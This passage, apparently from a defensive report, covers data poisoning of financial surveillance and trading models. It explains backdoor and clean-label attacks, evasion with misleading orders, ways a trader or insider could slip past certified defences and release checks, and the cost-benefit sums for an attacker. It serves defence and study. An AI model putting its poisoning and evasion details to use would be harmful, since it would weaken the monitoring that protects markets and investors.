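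They also tested Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that uses gradient matching. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts. The test missed 9 percent of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 3 percent of clean ones. The detection result is encouraging because the attack leaves the target image and its label unchanged in the training data. But even a false alarm rate of 1.6 percent would wrongly flag 160,000 sequences in an archive of ten million.

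### When real manipulation is unusual too

Suppose an archive contains ten million order sequences, 100 of them manipulative, and a filter removes the strangest 0.1 percent, or 10,000 sequences. If those include 80 of the manipulative ones, a classifier has only 20 left to learn from. Those 20 would tend to be the ones that look most like ordinary trading, so the classifier would also lose the clearest examples of manipulation.

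The filter removed manipulated sequences because it works well as a manipulation detector. One in 125 of the removed sequences contains manipulation, compared with one in 100,000 in the whole archive. This could happen with real data too. Deleting every day that Chen and Hybinette's options detector flagged in 2024 would have removed all ten days the regulator had identified as manipulated.

Losing these examples can also make the remaining data easier to poison. If all 100 cases were of one kind and correctly labelled, an adversary would need about 25 similar examples with false labels to bring the learned score down to 0.80. If the filter left only 20 cases, five would be enough. An adversary might also design poisoned examples that make the filter discard useful legitimate ones, which Koh and colleagues mentioned but did not test.

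Removing unusual sequences may help an anomaly detector, because taking 80 of the 100 manipulative sequences out of its training data makes it less likely to treat similar ones as normal later. But the filter also removes 9,920 legitimate sequences, perhaps from crashes or option expiries, so the detector may raise false alerts whenever similar conditions return.

A team training a classifier can exempt confirmed manipulation from the filter. Suppose investigators have confirmed 40 of the 100 cases, and the other 60 are in the archive labelled "legitimate". If the filter catches the same 80 percent of those 60, it removes 48 mislabelled cases, while the exemption keeps all 40 correctly labelled ones. However, the exemption would also keep any legitimate trading that an insider had falsely labelled as confirmed manipulation. There are few confirmed cases, so the team could check them by hand.

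The exemption doesn't solve the problem of unusual but honest trading. If the filter removes most market-making sequences that resemble layering, the classifier will be worse at distinguishing the two. Keeping all of these sequences would also keep any poisoned examples from a trader who imitated market making.

### Review instead of deletion

The team can send flagged sequences to analysts instead of deleting them. An analyst who finds manipulation labelled as legitimate can correct the label, adding to the scarce examples of manipulation. Honest but unusual trading can go back into the training data. BayesClean's middle band is meant for this kind of inspection, but the researchers rejected those records in their experiments, so the results don't show how much human review would help.

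Human reviewers and automatic filters catch different poisoned examples. Koh and colleagues note that their poison could still look odd to a person, because a list of word counts that passes a filter may not correspond to any grammatical sentence. Clean-label poison may fool an expert but still be a statistical outlier.

But reviewing all 10,000 sequences would take 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each. If an analyst has 125 hours a month for this work, a team that adds ten million sequences a month needs 20 analysts for the training data alone. Only one in 125 of the sequences they review will be manipulative. The work would partly overlap with reviewing ordinary alerts, since the surveillance model may already have flagged some of the same sequences.

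Comparing the main model with a simpler, trusted one takes fewer resources to choose cases. O'Reilly's post suggests recording large disagreements between the two and referring those cases to human analysts. It warns that the trusted model also needs protection from tampering. In surveillance, the trusted model might be an older classifier or a set of fixed rules. It would be less useful against a new form of manipulation that it could not recognise.

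Reviewing only a random sample would also take less work but, like random rechecks of analysts' labels, would probably miss a small poisoning campaign. Even an analyst who reviews the poisoned sequences is unlikely to recognise them if each looks like legitimate trading on its own.

Grouping the flagged sequences by customer saves time. If the 10,000 sequences come from 400 customers and an analyst spends an hour on each, the review takes 400 hours instead of 2,500. Grouping also makes poison easier to recognise, because the analyst can see patterns that don't show in any single sequence. An hour might not be enough for a market maker with thousands of flagged sequences, so the team would have to review only a sample of them.

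Grouping sequences by customer also keeps a trader from crowding other sequences out of the review queue. If a filter always flags the 10,000 strangest sequences, a trader who sends 2,000 very strange but harmless ones pushes 2,000 others off the list and back into the training data unreviewed. If the team instead selects customers for review and counts each as one case, those 2,000 sequences take up only one place.

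## Training methods that limit what poisoned data can do

Filters miss poisoned examples that look typical, so a surveillance team may also want a training method that limits the effect of poisoned examples. The team can ignore the examples that the model fits worst, cap how far each example moves the weights, or train many models on separate parts of the data and take a majority vote of their outputs. Some of these methods come with a certificate, a proof that no attack up to a stated size can change a particular classification. Most certificates measure that size in training examples, and one trader can supply thousands, so a single trader could exceed the limit.

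### Trimmed and reweighted losses

A trimmed loss leaves out badly fitting examples during training instead of beforehand. At each step, the program computes the loss of every example in the batch, drops the examples with the highest losses (say, the top 5 percent), and adjusts the weights using the rest. It chooses again at each step, so an example dropped early can be used later once the model fits it better.

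Suppose the program drops the k examples with the highest loss, and at most k examples in the training set are poisoned. If a poisoned example survives, at least one clean example with a loss at least as high must have been dropped. So the loss of any remaining poisoned example is no higher than the highest loss among the clean examples. This keeps out crude poison, such as the layering sequence with a false "legitimate" label and a loss of 2.41, but not poison designed to have a low loss, like the decoy attack in the previous section.

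Trimming has to start early in a deep network's training. Zhao and colleagues note that these networks can memorise poisoned examples without doing noticeably worse on clean data. A memorised example has a low loss, so trimming would miss it. Early in training, however, the model hasn't yet learned the rare forms of manipulation. A correctly labelled manipulative case that scores 0.10 has a loss of 2.30, so the program would probably drop it along with the false label. Trimming only the examples labelled "legitimate" avoids this, although it still removes some unusual honest trading.

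A gentler version reduces an example's weight instead of dropping it. If the weight is 0.5 divided by the loss, capped at 1, the false label counts for 0.21 of a normal example. A hundred such labels would still count for about 21 normal examples. Both versions need little extra computation, because training calculates the losses anyway.

### Capping each example's pull

Gradient clipping limits how hard any one example can pull on the model. The program cuts every number in an example's gradient to lie between −κ and κ before averaging over the batch. Replacing n honest examples in a batch of b can then change a weight directly, in one step with learning rate α, by at most

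$$\frac{2\alpha n \kappa}{b}.$$

If each example's gradient is clipped to a norm of κ = 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.02, replacing five examples in a batch of 1,000 with poisoned ones changes that step's weight update by at most 0.00002. But even a small change in the weights also changes the gradients of the clean examples, and these indirect effects accumulate over thousands of steps.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tracks both effects. For each weight, the program keeps a range containing every value that a permitted attack could have produced, and updates it at every training step. It certifies a verdict if every combination of weights within the final ranges gives that verdict. For example, if the weighted sum for the layering case must lie between 1.8 and 2.6, the score lies between 0.86 and 0.93, so no permitted attack can bring it below the 0.80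 threshold. If the sum's range started at 1.2, the score might be as low as 0.77 and the program would not certify the verdict, even if no real attack could lower the score that far.

This typically less than doubles the training time. The main drawback is that the ranges are too wide, because the method assumes the worst case for every weight at once, which no single attack could achieve. Guarantees get weaker as the network grows, and useful ones often require large batches or less training. Guarantees are also stronger for two-class models, which include most surveillance classifiers, than for models with many classes.

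Sosnin and colleagues tested small networks that predict household electricity use and obtained meaningful limits on the error even when the adversary could slightly alter every record. These records are numerical, like order features, but the guarantee covers small edits to existing values. It therefore fits an insider better than a trader who adds whole new records. In another test, they retrained only the last layer of a retinal-scan network to recognise an extra disease. The adversary had to mislabel at least 600 of the 3,000 new scans in each batch before the certified accuracy fell to the level of the original model.

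Tighter certificates take much more computation. On an artificial problem with 128 training points, ten weights and one flipped label, the fast method produced ranges with a total width of 340 in about two seconds. An exact formulation reduced this to 15 but took 54 minutes. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general framework for exact certificates of ordinary, unmodified training. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding a prediction's exact robustness is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known method is fast in every case and scale is likely to remain a problem.

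### Adding noise with differential privacy

Differential privacy combines clipping with random noise. Its original purpose was to hide whether any one person's record was in the data. A training method M meets the definition if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

$$P(M(A) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(B) \in S) + \delta.$$

Smaller values of ε and δ make the two datasets harder to tell apart, which also limits poisoning. For example, if δ = 0, ε = 0.1, and a model trained on clean data has a 1 percent chance of missing the planned layering, each replaced record can multiply that chance by at most 1.105. After ten poisoned records, the chance is at most 2.7 percent, but after 46 the bound reaches 99 percent, which is too high to be useful.

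The guarantee also limits how much honest data can change the model. If the model has a 1 percent chance of catching a new form of manipulation, replacing ten ordinary records with ten confirmed cases can raise that chance to at most 2.7 percent. For a surveillance team that learns from a few cases, this may be a worse problem than the noise. Sosnin and colleagues add that the team must set the privacy parameters in advance and that private training may introduce harmful biases.

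### Training many models and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get a certificate from a simple design. A program computes a hash of each training example and uses it to put the example into one of k groups. It trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every new case. An inserted example lands in only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning verdict has n₁ votes and the other has n₂, the number of insertions or deletions that cannot change the result is

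$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the losing verdict and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 250 models vote 180 to 70 that a sequence is manipulative, and a tie counts as legitimate. Then ρ is 109/2 rounded down, or 54. Each poisoned example can switch one vote, which cuts the lead by two. After 54 switches the vote is 126 to 124, and the sequence is still flagged. A 55th switch would produce a tie, and the sequence would be classed as legitimate. Altering an existing record counts as one deletion plus one insertion and may affect two groups, so the alert is certain to survive only 27 alterations.

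The proof covers every possible attack of that size. But in the thinly traded stock from earlier, one trader supplied 500 of the 5,000 order sequences. With 250 groups, the average group has 20 sequences, two of them from this trader, and about 34 groups would have none from this trader. The trader could therefore affect about 216 models, far more than the 54 the certificate covers. The attack might still fail, because two poisoned sequences in 20 may not change a model's vote, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

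The vote also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method only on images. For at least half of the test images, the vote would stay correct despite as many insertions or deletions as the last column shows.

| Images | Models | Accuracy without poison | Insertions or deletions tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
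| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Road signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

On the photographs, 250 models tolerated only five changes, far below the 54 in the example, because they rarely agreed by a wide margin. The results were much better when the adversary could change only labels, because every model could then learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels had to be split into groups. A vote of 1,000 models classified 89.0 percent of the photographs correctly and tolerated 392 false labels. This version suits cases where a corrupt analyst can falsify verdicts but can't alter orders.

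Splitting the data also causes a problem for surveillance when there are few confirmed cases of manipulation. If an archive contains 100, at most 100 of the 250 models will be trained on one, and the others can't learn what manipulation looks like, so the vote could never reach the 126 needed for an alert. The team could give every model the same hand-checked confirmed cases and split only the remaining data. The certificate would then cover poison in the split data but not in the shared cases.

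*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the vote's guarantee by reusing each example in several models. There may be little room for further improvement. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture holds and the methods use the most data-efficient learner.

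Sosnin and colleagues compared the guarantees from their weight ranges with published results for the vote, against false labels on handwritten digits. The vote gave stronger guarantees in every setting tested. Their method took seconds, while they estimated that training 3,000 voting models would take about 20 hours. Levine and Feizi's timings imply 8 to 14 hours.

### A test on malware

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) reports the most informative test on security data. The test used EMBER, a set of 600,000 training files with 2,351 features each, and poisoned 0.1 percent of it with a backdoor that changed three features. PECAN adds a check to the vote. If it can't prove that a trigger of limited size would leave a model's answer unchanged, that model abstains, and the abstention counts against the leading verdict. FPA, another method in the comparison, divides the features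 among the models rather than the files.

| Defence (3,000 groups for the vote and PECAN) | Malware with trigger wrongly accepted | Malware with trigger, no certified verdict | Ordinary files classified correctly | Ordinary files, no certified verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | – | 98% | – |
| Plain vote | 34% | 24% | 79% | 5% |
| PECAN | 2% | 68% | 42% | 56% |
| PECAN, forced to answer | 25% | – | 89% | – |
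| FPA | 0.7% | 65% | 76% | 23% |

PECAN nearly eliminated the attack, but mostly by withholding verdicts. About 2,700 of the 3,000 models had to agree to certify a verdict against alterations to 600 files. A surveillance team could send uncertified cases to analysts, but if PECAN withheld verdicts as often as it did on ordinary files, analysts would receive 5.6 million of every ten million sequences. FPA did better against this attack because the trigger was small and fixed, but it doesn't protect against inserted records, the kind an outside trader supplies.

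The plain vote let through a third of the malware, although *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes voting as a defence against backdoors too. That paper assumes that adding the trigger would not make a model trained on clean data misclassify the input. The vote guarantees only that poisoning does not change the classification, so the certified classification is wrong if the trigger alone makes malware look harmless.

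BagFlip, a noisier alternative from Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, did worse on this kind of data. It trains models on random samples with randomly changed features and labels. In PECAN's tests, 20 percent of the features could be changed for handwritten digits, but only about 5 percent for the malware data, which was too few for a useful guarantee. The features of trading orders might be similarly fragile.

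No published certificate appears to cover a model trained on order-book data. Zeng and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers still validate many defences for financial AI on simplified benchmarks instead of under real operating conditions.

### Counting accounts instead of orders

The team can measure the protection in accounts instead of records by computing the hash from the customer code alone. All of a customer's records then go to the same group, whether there are five or 50,000. With the same vote of 180 to 70, an attacker with 54 accounts cannot change the verdict, however many orders those accounts send. The trader with 500 sequences now controls one vote instead of 216.

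The guarantee fails if one person controls 55 accounts that appear unrelated. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, advise against relying on counts of examples, partly because one attacker can pose as many users. Counting accounts has the same weakness. If investigators discover that 30 of the accounts share an owner, the team can assign them a single code and retrain, so they count once. The team could also use 1,000 groups. A vote of 720 to 280 would then tolerate 219 accounts, but each model would have a quarter as much data.

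The method can also misclassify large honest customers. If the market has 20 market makers, at most 20 of the 250 models will have been trained on data from one. The other 230 might classify market making as layering and outvote them, and the certificate would protect that wrong verdict as firmly as a correct one.

The proof also assumes that each customer's data reaches only one model, which isn't true when features come from the shared order book. The false buy orders in the layering example changed the imbalance of the whole book, which is a feature in the records of everyone who traded at that moment, so one account could alter training examples in many groups. Levine and Feizi corrected a small leak of the same kind in the code they built on, which scaled each group's images using averages from the full dataset. To keep the guarantee, the surveillance team would have to restrict the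 models to features of each account's own orders, and the models would lose much of the context that distinguishes layering from market making.

### Counting months instead of accounts

Splitting the data by time avoids this problem. In Wang and Feizi's method, the surveillance team trains a new model each period on the latest data, and the most recent models vote. The guarantee assumes a limit on how long an attack lasts, rather than on how many examples or accounts it involves.

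Suppose 24 models, each trained on a different month of data, vote 20 to 4 that a sequence is manipulative. Seven poisoned months could switch at most seven votes, leaving a majority of 13 to 11. An attack lasting seven months or less therefore can't change the result, even if it places huge numbers of orders from thousands of accounts. If each model were trained on three months of data, a single poisoned month would affect three models, and the result would be guaranteed only against attacks lasting five months or less.

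The proof assumes that the adversary can't set the dates on records, which suits exchange data because the exchange timestamps each order. The proof doesn't cover an insider who edits old records, or an analyst who changes the label on an old case, unless the team dates each record by its latest change. Wang and Feizi's benchmark consists of news headlines, not financial data. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) addresses the related problem of certifying a model that learns online against an adversary who adapts as the model learns.

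Time-based voting is slow to detect new forms of manipulation. Only models trained after a new form appears can learn it, and an alert needs votes from 13 of them, so the ensemble could take 13 months to raise its first alert.

### Checks before a new model goes live

A surveillance team can test a model for signs of poisoning without changing how it is trained. One check is to run a fixed set of past manipulation cases through each new model before release. These cases have to stay out of the training data, which further reduces the already small number of manipulation examples the model can learn from.

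The size of the library determines what it can reveal. If poisoning makes the model miss a fraction f of layering episodes that it used to catch, and the library holds m independent layering cases, the chance that at least one exposes the problem is

$$1-(1-f)^m.$$

A library of 60 cases has a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one miss if the model misses one episode in 20, but only a 45 percent chance if it misses one in 100. Recording scores as well as alerts makes the test more sensitive. A case whose score falls from 0.91 to 0.82 still raises an alert, but the fall needs an explanation. Like the tests of a supplier's model described earlier, the library will probably miss a backdoor.

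The team can also compare each new model with an older one, but comparing it only with its immediate predecessor misses slow poisoning. Suppose the team blocks any release that lowers a library case's score by more than 0.05. A case could score 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.82 and 0.79 in successive versions without breaking the rule, even though the last version no longer flags it. Comparison with the first version would have blocked the 0.85 model. The reference model gets out of date, so harmless disagreements will increase each year and the team will occasionally have to choose a new reference, preferably after carefully reviewing its training data.

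Fixed rules can back up a model because training data can't change them. A rule might raise an alert when an account cancels orders at least ten times as large as its trade on the other side. In the layering example the ratio is 24, so the rule would raise an alert whatever the model had learned. A trader who knew the rule could keep the ratio below ten, but that would limit the false orders to under 5,000 shares instead of 12,000.

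Rules produce false alerts and miss new schemes. They can also be poisoned indirectly. If staff raise a threshold whenever a rule produces too many harmless alerts, a trader can trigger harmless alerts on purpose to get it raised. Staff should review what caused the alerts before changing the threshold.

### Tracing a miss back to the training data

When investigators find manipulation that the model missed, the team needs to know whether poisoned examples caused the miss. It can start by looking for training examples that pushed the model in that direction. Let g_m be the gradient of the missed case under the false label "legitimate", and g_i the gradient of training example i. The product

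$$g_m \cdot g_i$$

is positive if training on example i tended to lower the missed case's score. With g_m at (6, 2), an example at (2, 1) gets 14 and one at (−1, 1) gets −4. The team can add up these values over several saved stages of training, then total them by customer, because carefully designed poison may spread its effect over many examples.

A related technique, the influence function, estimates how the model would have behaved without a given training example. Sosnin and colleagues note that these estimates are fast but can be inaccurate for non-convex models such as deep networks, so they are best treated as leads. To confirm a lead, the team can retrain the model several times with and without the suspected customer's records. If the missed case scores about 0.75 with the records and 0.90 without them, and repeated runs vary by only 0.02, the records probably caused the miss. They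 may still reflect honest activity, so investigators would need other evidence of intent.

Partition-and-vote training makes tracing easier. If the team grouped the data by account, it can start with the models that voted "legitimate" and then retrain only the one that used the suspect's records. The team still needs the rollback records described earlier to find labels and simulators that depended on the bad data. Sosnin and colleagues' method can also certify that removing up to n examples would leave a prediction unchanged, so investigators could use it to identify old verdicts they don't need to recheck.

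### How often to retrain

Slower retraining gives analysts more time to find poisoned data and an adversary fewer chances to build on earlier success. If a trader can make a manipulation 20 percent larger after each retraining, it could grow to 8.9 times its original size in a year of monthly retraining, but only 2.1 times with quarterly retraining. In the Milan bank experiment, though, retraining every two weeks instead of weekly usually made little difference, so the benefit may depend on much longer intervals.

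Retraining less often also delays the response to new forms of manipulation. If investigators need two months to confirm enough cases, monthly retraining adds an average of half a month before the model is trained on them, while yearly retraining adds six months. If each new scheme costs other traders $20,000 a month (an invented figure), they lose $110,000 more per scheme with yearly retraining than with monthly.

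The team can add different kinds of data at different speeds. An outside trader who wants the model to miss manipulation usually needs examples labelled "legitimate", while new schemes enter the training data as confirmed manipulation. The team could therefore add confirmed cases within days, after two people have checked them, and quarantine only the unreviewed legitimate trading for months. Artificial frauds of the kind tested in Milan could also go in quickly, since the bank creates them itself. This schedule doesn't help against an insider who falsifies confirmed cases. It also doesn't suit an anomaly detector, which learns only from normal trading, so the team has to choose between updating it quickly and protecting it from poisoned data. Fixed rules and an older reference model matter more in that case.

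## When poisoning would be worth the cost and whether it has happened

Defences against poisoning take money and analysts' time and reduce accuracy somewhat, so a surveillance team has to judge how likely an attack is, starting with when a trader would benefit from one. A trader can already evade alerts by reshaping each manipulation to get past the current model, so poisoning is worthwhile only when it is a better option than evasion. On the invented figures below, it usually isn't, except when evasion would spoil the manipulation or the adversary works inside the institution. Attackers have tried to poison spam and malware filters, but there is no confirmed public case of anyone poisoning a financial surveillance model.

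### The adversary's sum

Suppose one manipulation earns a trader a gain G. With probability d, investigators catch the trader, who then gives back the gain and pays a penalty F. The expected profit is

$$(1-d)G - dF = G - d(G+F).$$

Poisoning that lowers the probability from d₀ to d₁ therefore adds (d₀ − d₁)(G + F) to the value of each manipulation. If the trader plans N manipulations after the model retrains, and the poison has a probability s of surviving to retraining and working as intended, the attack is worth

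$$V = sN(d_0-d_1)(G+F) - C,$$

where C is the cost of carrying it out.

A trader might gain $50,000 from each manipulation that goes undetected and pay a $100,000 penalty for each one that is caught. If poisoning cuts the chance of getting caught from 30 to 10 percent, each manipulation is worth $30,000 more on average, and 20 of them are worth $600,000 more. With a 30 percent chance that the poison survives, the attack is worth $180,000 before costs. To survive, the poison has to get past the analysts, get past a filter and move the score far enough. If the chances of these were 70, 70 and 60 percent, it would do all three about 29 percent of the time, close to the 30 percent assumed here.

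If five of the 20 opportunities pass before the model is retrained, the poison can help with only 15, and its value falls to $135,000. The trader also risks being caught, because every poisoned example leaves a record under the trader's customer code. Suppose the trader places 500 misleading order sequences as seed trades, meaning trades made only to become training data, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to the penalty. The chance that at least one does is 39 percent, so the expected penalty is about $39,000. That leaves about $96,000 to pay for the seed trades.

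### When evasion pays better

A trader who shapes each manipulation to get past the current model doesn't have to wait. If evasion lowers the chance of getting caught from 30 to 15 percent at once, it is worth 20 × 0.15 × $150,000, or $450,000, two and a half times as much as the poisoning. Write d_e for the chance of getting caught with evasion. If both methods cost the same and apply to the same number of manipulations, poisoning wins only when

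$$s > \frac{d_0-d_e}{d_0-d_1}.$$

In the example, poisoning beats evasion only if the poison's chance of survival is above 75 percent. Even if the poison made the trader undetectable (d₁ = 0), that chance would have to be above 50 percent. If the example's original poison had a 30 percent chance of survival, poisoning would be better only if evasion couldn't get the chance of detection below 24 percent.

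The trader could also combine poisoning with evasion. If successful poisoning would cut the remaining risk from 15 to 10 percent, it would add $45,000 to the value of evasion, or about $34,000 after the same delay. That is less than the $39,000 expected penalty for the seed trades, so a trader who is good at evasion has little reason to poison the model as well.

The comparison changes if evasion makes the manipulation less profitable. In the layering example, smaller false orders might escape an alert but also move the price less. Suppose the gain falls from $50,000 to $30,000:

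| Method | Expected profit per manipulation | Improvement over 20 manipulations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $5,000 | – |
| Evasion with a $30,000 gain | $10,500 | $110,000 |
| Poisoning with a $50,000 gain | $14,000 | $180,000 |

Poisoning now earns more than evasion before costs, because the trader can keep using the original, more profitable version of the scheme. The two methods are equally profitable when evasion leaves a gain of about $34,000. So poisoning is most attractive when a scheme works only in a form that the current model easily detects.

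Among other simplifications, the formula assumes the trader can carry on after getting caught, whereas a first penalty often ends a career. If the trader stops at the first detection, the improvement is about $87,000 from poisoning and $160,000 from evasion with the full gain, so evasion is still better, though by less. Even with a 10 percent risk of detection each time, the trader has a 12 percent chance of completing all 20 manipulations undetected.

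The formula also assumes that the trader would manipulate the market anyway. With these gains and penalties, manipulation pays only if the chance of getting caught is below one third. Suppose that chance starts at 50 percent and successful poisoning would cut it to 10 percent. A trader who can't tell whether the poisoning worked faces an average risk of 38 percent and an expected loss of $7,000 per manipulation, so it makes sense not to manipulate. An outside trader could easily be in this position because regulators don't reveal their models' scores.

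### What misleading orders cost

No one seems to have published measurements of what it costs to poison a surveillance model with real orders. The closest figures come from studies of evasion attacks on trading algorithms, in which the attacker also has to place misleading orders.

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) used Nasdaq order-book data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. Its models predicted from one minute of order-book data whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later. A simulated attacker added orders at the ten best buying and selling prices to make the prediction wrong.

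A successful attack needed between about $5,300 and $53,800 in capital on average, depending on the stock and the model. This is the total value of the orders, which the attacker must be able to pay for if they all execute. The average cost, meaning the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares over the minute, was less than $1. Few orders executed in so short a time, and prices rose about as often as they fell, so gains and losses largely cancelled out. This average excludes transaction fees and is a poor guide to how much an attacker could lose in a single attack. Other participants also couldn't react to the false orders, because the simulation replayed recorded trading.

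These attacks cut one network's accuracy on Ford stock from 37 percent to 7, while random orders with a budget of more than $2 million lowered it by only about three points. But the attacker knew the model and could see the whole minute of trading in advance. In a more realistic version, the attacker prepared one pattern of orders on past data and used it without knowing what would happen next. The pattern changed between 9.5 and 40 percent of the correct Ford predictions it targeted, with orders equal to about 1 percent of the volume in the order book.

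Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) object in *Taking Over the Stock Market* that this method suits only stocks with low trading volume, because the order book for a busy stock can change before the attacker finishes placing orders. Their own attacker alters the price data on its way to the trading algorithm, as a hacker or a dishonest broker could. This requires access to the data feed but avoids trading losses, since the attacker places no orders.

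Misleading orders were more expensive in the simulated market in *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021). One trader used a surrogate model, trained only on the public order book, to design orders that would mislead a market maker. The market maker's average profit fell to 67 percent of its usual level, but the adversarial trader lost about 50,000 units of the simulation's money over 200 rounds of trading. Ordinary investors' average loss fell from 4,000 to 2,000. Random orders reduced the market maker's profit to 71 percent of its usual level, so designing the orders to mislead lowered it by only four more percentage points.

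The two studies differ partly because their orders were exposed for different lengths of time. Goldblum and colleagues counted the cost of single one-minute attacks, whereas Miot's trader placed new orders throughout the book in every round, where other agents could trade against them. A poisoner would probably be closer to Miot's trader, because the seed trades have to continue for weeks.

The false buy orders for 12,000 shares in the layering example would require about $240,000 in capital, which the trader could reuse for each of the 500 seed sequences. Suppose the orders in ten of the sequences execute in full and the price drops by five cents before the trader can sell. Each of those sequences would lose $600, or $6,000 in all. On these assumptions, the orders are the cheapest part of the attack. Subtracting that $6,000, the $45,000 lost to delay and the $39,000 in expected penalties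 leaves about $90,000 of the original $180,000.

### Gains and penalties in real cases

The hypothetical penalty is twice the gain, which seems about right based on US spoofing cases. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, obtained the following amounts in three well-known cases.

| Defendant | Year | Gains given up | Civil penalty | Penalty as a multiple of gains |
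|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Coscia and his firm, Panther | 2013 | $1.4 million | $1.4 million | 1.0 |
| Navinder Sarao | 2016 | $12.9 million | $25.7 million | 2.0 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 2020 | $172 million | $436 million | 2.5 |

With these multiples, spoofing is profitable on average as long as the chance of getting caught is below 50, 33 and 28 percent respectively. JPMorgan also paid $312 million in restitution, and counting that as a penalty lowers the last figure to 19 percent. Coscia later received a three-year prison sentence. A trader who fears prison would place more value on reducing the chance of getting caught, but this raises the value of evasion as much as that of poisoning.

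The CFTC found that JPMorgan's traders placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders over about eight years. They therefore probably gained less than $1,000 per order, so the $50,000 in the example corresponds to many false orders rather than one episode.

Some alleged schemes are much larger. In July 2025 the Indian securities regulator impounded about 48 billion rupees ($570 million) from the trading firm Jane Street in the BANKNIFTY case that Chen and Hybinette used to test their detector. The order was interim, and Jane Street disputed the allegations. If the gain and the penalty in the example were both 100 times as large, poisoning would be worth $18 million before costs, and evasion would be worth $45 million. Larger stakes make the fixed costs of poisoning easier to cover but don't change which method is better.

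All these figures come from cases regulators discovered, so they show what a manipulator stands to lose but not how often manipulators go undetected. The detection probabilities in the example remain guesses.

### Who might still choose poisoning

A repeat manipulator can spread the cost of the seed trades over many later manipulations. With 200 manipulations instead of 20, the poisoning in the example is worth $1.8 million before costs, but evasion is worth $4.5 million, so repetition alone doesn't make poisoning the better choice. Poisoning suits a repeat manipulator best in a thinly traded market, where their share of trading is high enough to give the poison a good chance of working, and when the scheme would no longer be profitable if reshaped to avoid detection.

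An insider who can edit the training data and see the model's scores has much better odds, because they can check whether the poison has worked and try again if it hasn't. If this raises the survival chance to 80 percent, the attack is worth $480,000 before costs, slightly more than evasion. But an analyst who handles a trader's alerts can close them without waiting for the model to be retrained. Poisoning makes more sense for an engineer who doesn't review alerts, or for an employee who wants the protection to last after they leave. Either could also sell the same blind spot to several traders.

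Hostile insiders have gained access to financial firms' systems. North Korean operatives used AI-generated identities to get remote jobs at North American firms and gained access to internal systems, according to a report on a May 2025 workshop held by Canada's financial regulator, OSFI. OSFI describes these cases as exposing company and customer data, which is a simpler crime than poisoning a model.

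The costs and benefits are different for an organised fraud group because its poisoned examples can pay for themselves, as they did in the Milan bank simulation. The expected penalty is also small if the group operates anonymously through other people's accounts. Such a group might even poison a fraud detector unintentionally by continuing to steal. A deliberate campaign takes months of preparation, so the group would have to weigh it against quicker ways to steal.

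Attackers can steal very large sums without waiting for a model to retrain. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI, deepfakes, and supply chain compromise are rewriting the financial sector* (2026) describes a $1.5 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, in which the attackers exploited weaknesses in a supplier's wallet system. Arnold reports in *كيف أصبح الذكاء الاصطناعي أكبر تهديد للقطاع المالي العالمي* that a senior manager at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo transferred €95 million after a fake message and a deepfake phone call. The bank recovered about two thirds of the money, leaving the thieves with roughly €32 million.

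The formula applies least well to a state that wants to disrupt a market. In the formula, a manipulator who is caught loses the gain, but investigators can't reverse a crash. If prosecutors also can't reach the state's traders, the penalty is close to zero, and so is the value of avoiding detection after the event. Hiding from a surveillance model then helps the state only if an alert would stop the trading in time. Otherwise the state might prefer to overwhelm analysts with false alarms or attack trading models.

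Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues (2025), in *The Black Tuesday Attack*, argue for the last possibility. They propose that a state or a large company could nudge the prices of selected shares so that forecasting models predict a crash and trigger sales that cause one. They expect the attacker to lose money on the trades, consider the law only a small obstacle, and suggest rehearsing on a smaller market. This too is evasion, and the argument is untested. They cite earlier experiments for several of the steps, but do not show that enough real trading firms would react the same way at the same time.

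### The claim about March 2025

The most specific public claim of poisoning in finance is in an article from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It says that several Western financial institutions detected unusual algorithmic trading events in March 2025 that suggested poisoning attacks had "subtly altered data inputs and market signals". The alleged effects were distorted predictions, small arbitrage opportunities and less confidence in risk models. The article names no institution or source and says the details are confidential.

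No institution, regulator or news organisation appears to have confirmed these events publicly. They may still have happened, since a bank has good reasons to keep such an incident quiet. But without an account of the evidence, an outsider can't tell an attack from a software error or an ordinary market move. Nehemya and colleagues note that data anomalies are common in high-frequency trading because of software bugs, mistaken transaction requests and other causes.

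It is also doubtful that the article describes data poisoning. Mondaq's *Poisoned At The Source* warns against applying the term to data that are merely wrong or out of date. The Atlantic Council's phrase "data inputs and market signals" could refer to the information a finished model receives while trading, rather than to its training data. In the next paragraph, the article warns that a single "universal adversarial perturbation" can fool trading models. Nehemya and colleagues studied this evasion technique, and the article's wording is close to their abstract.

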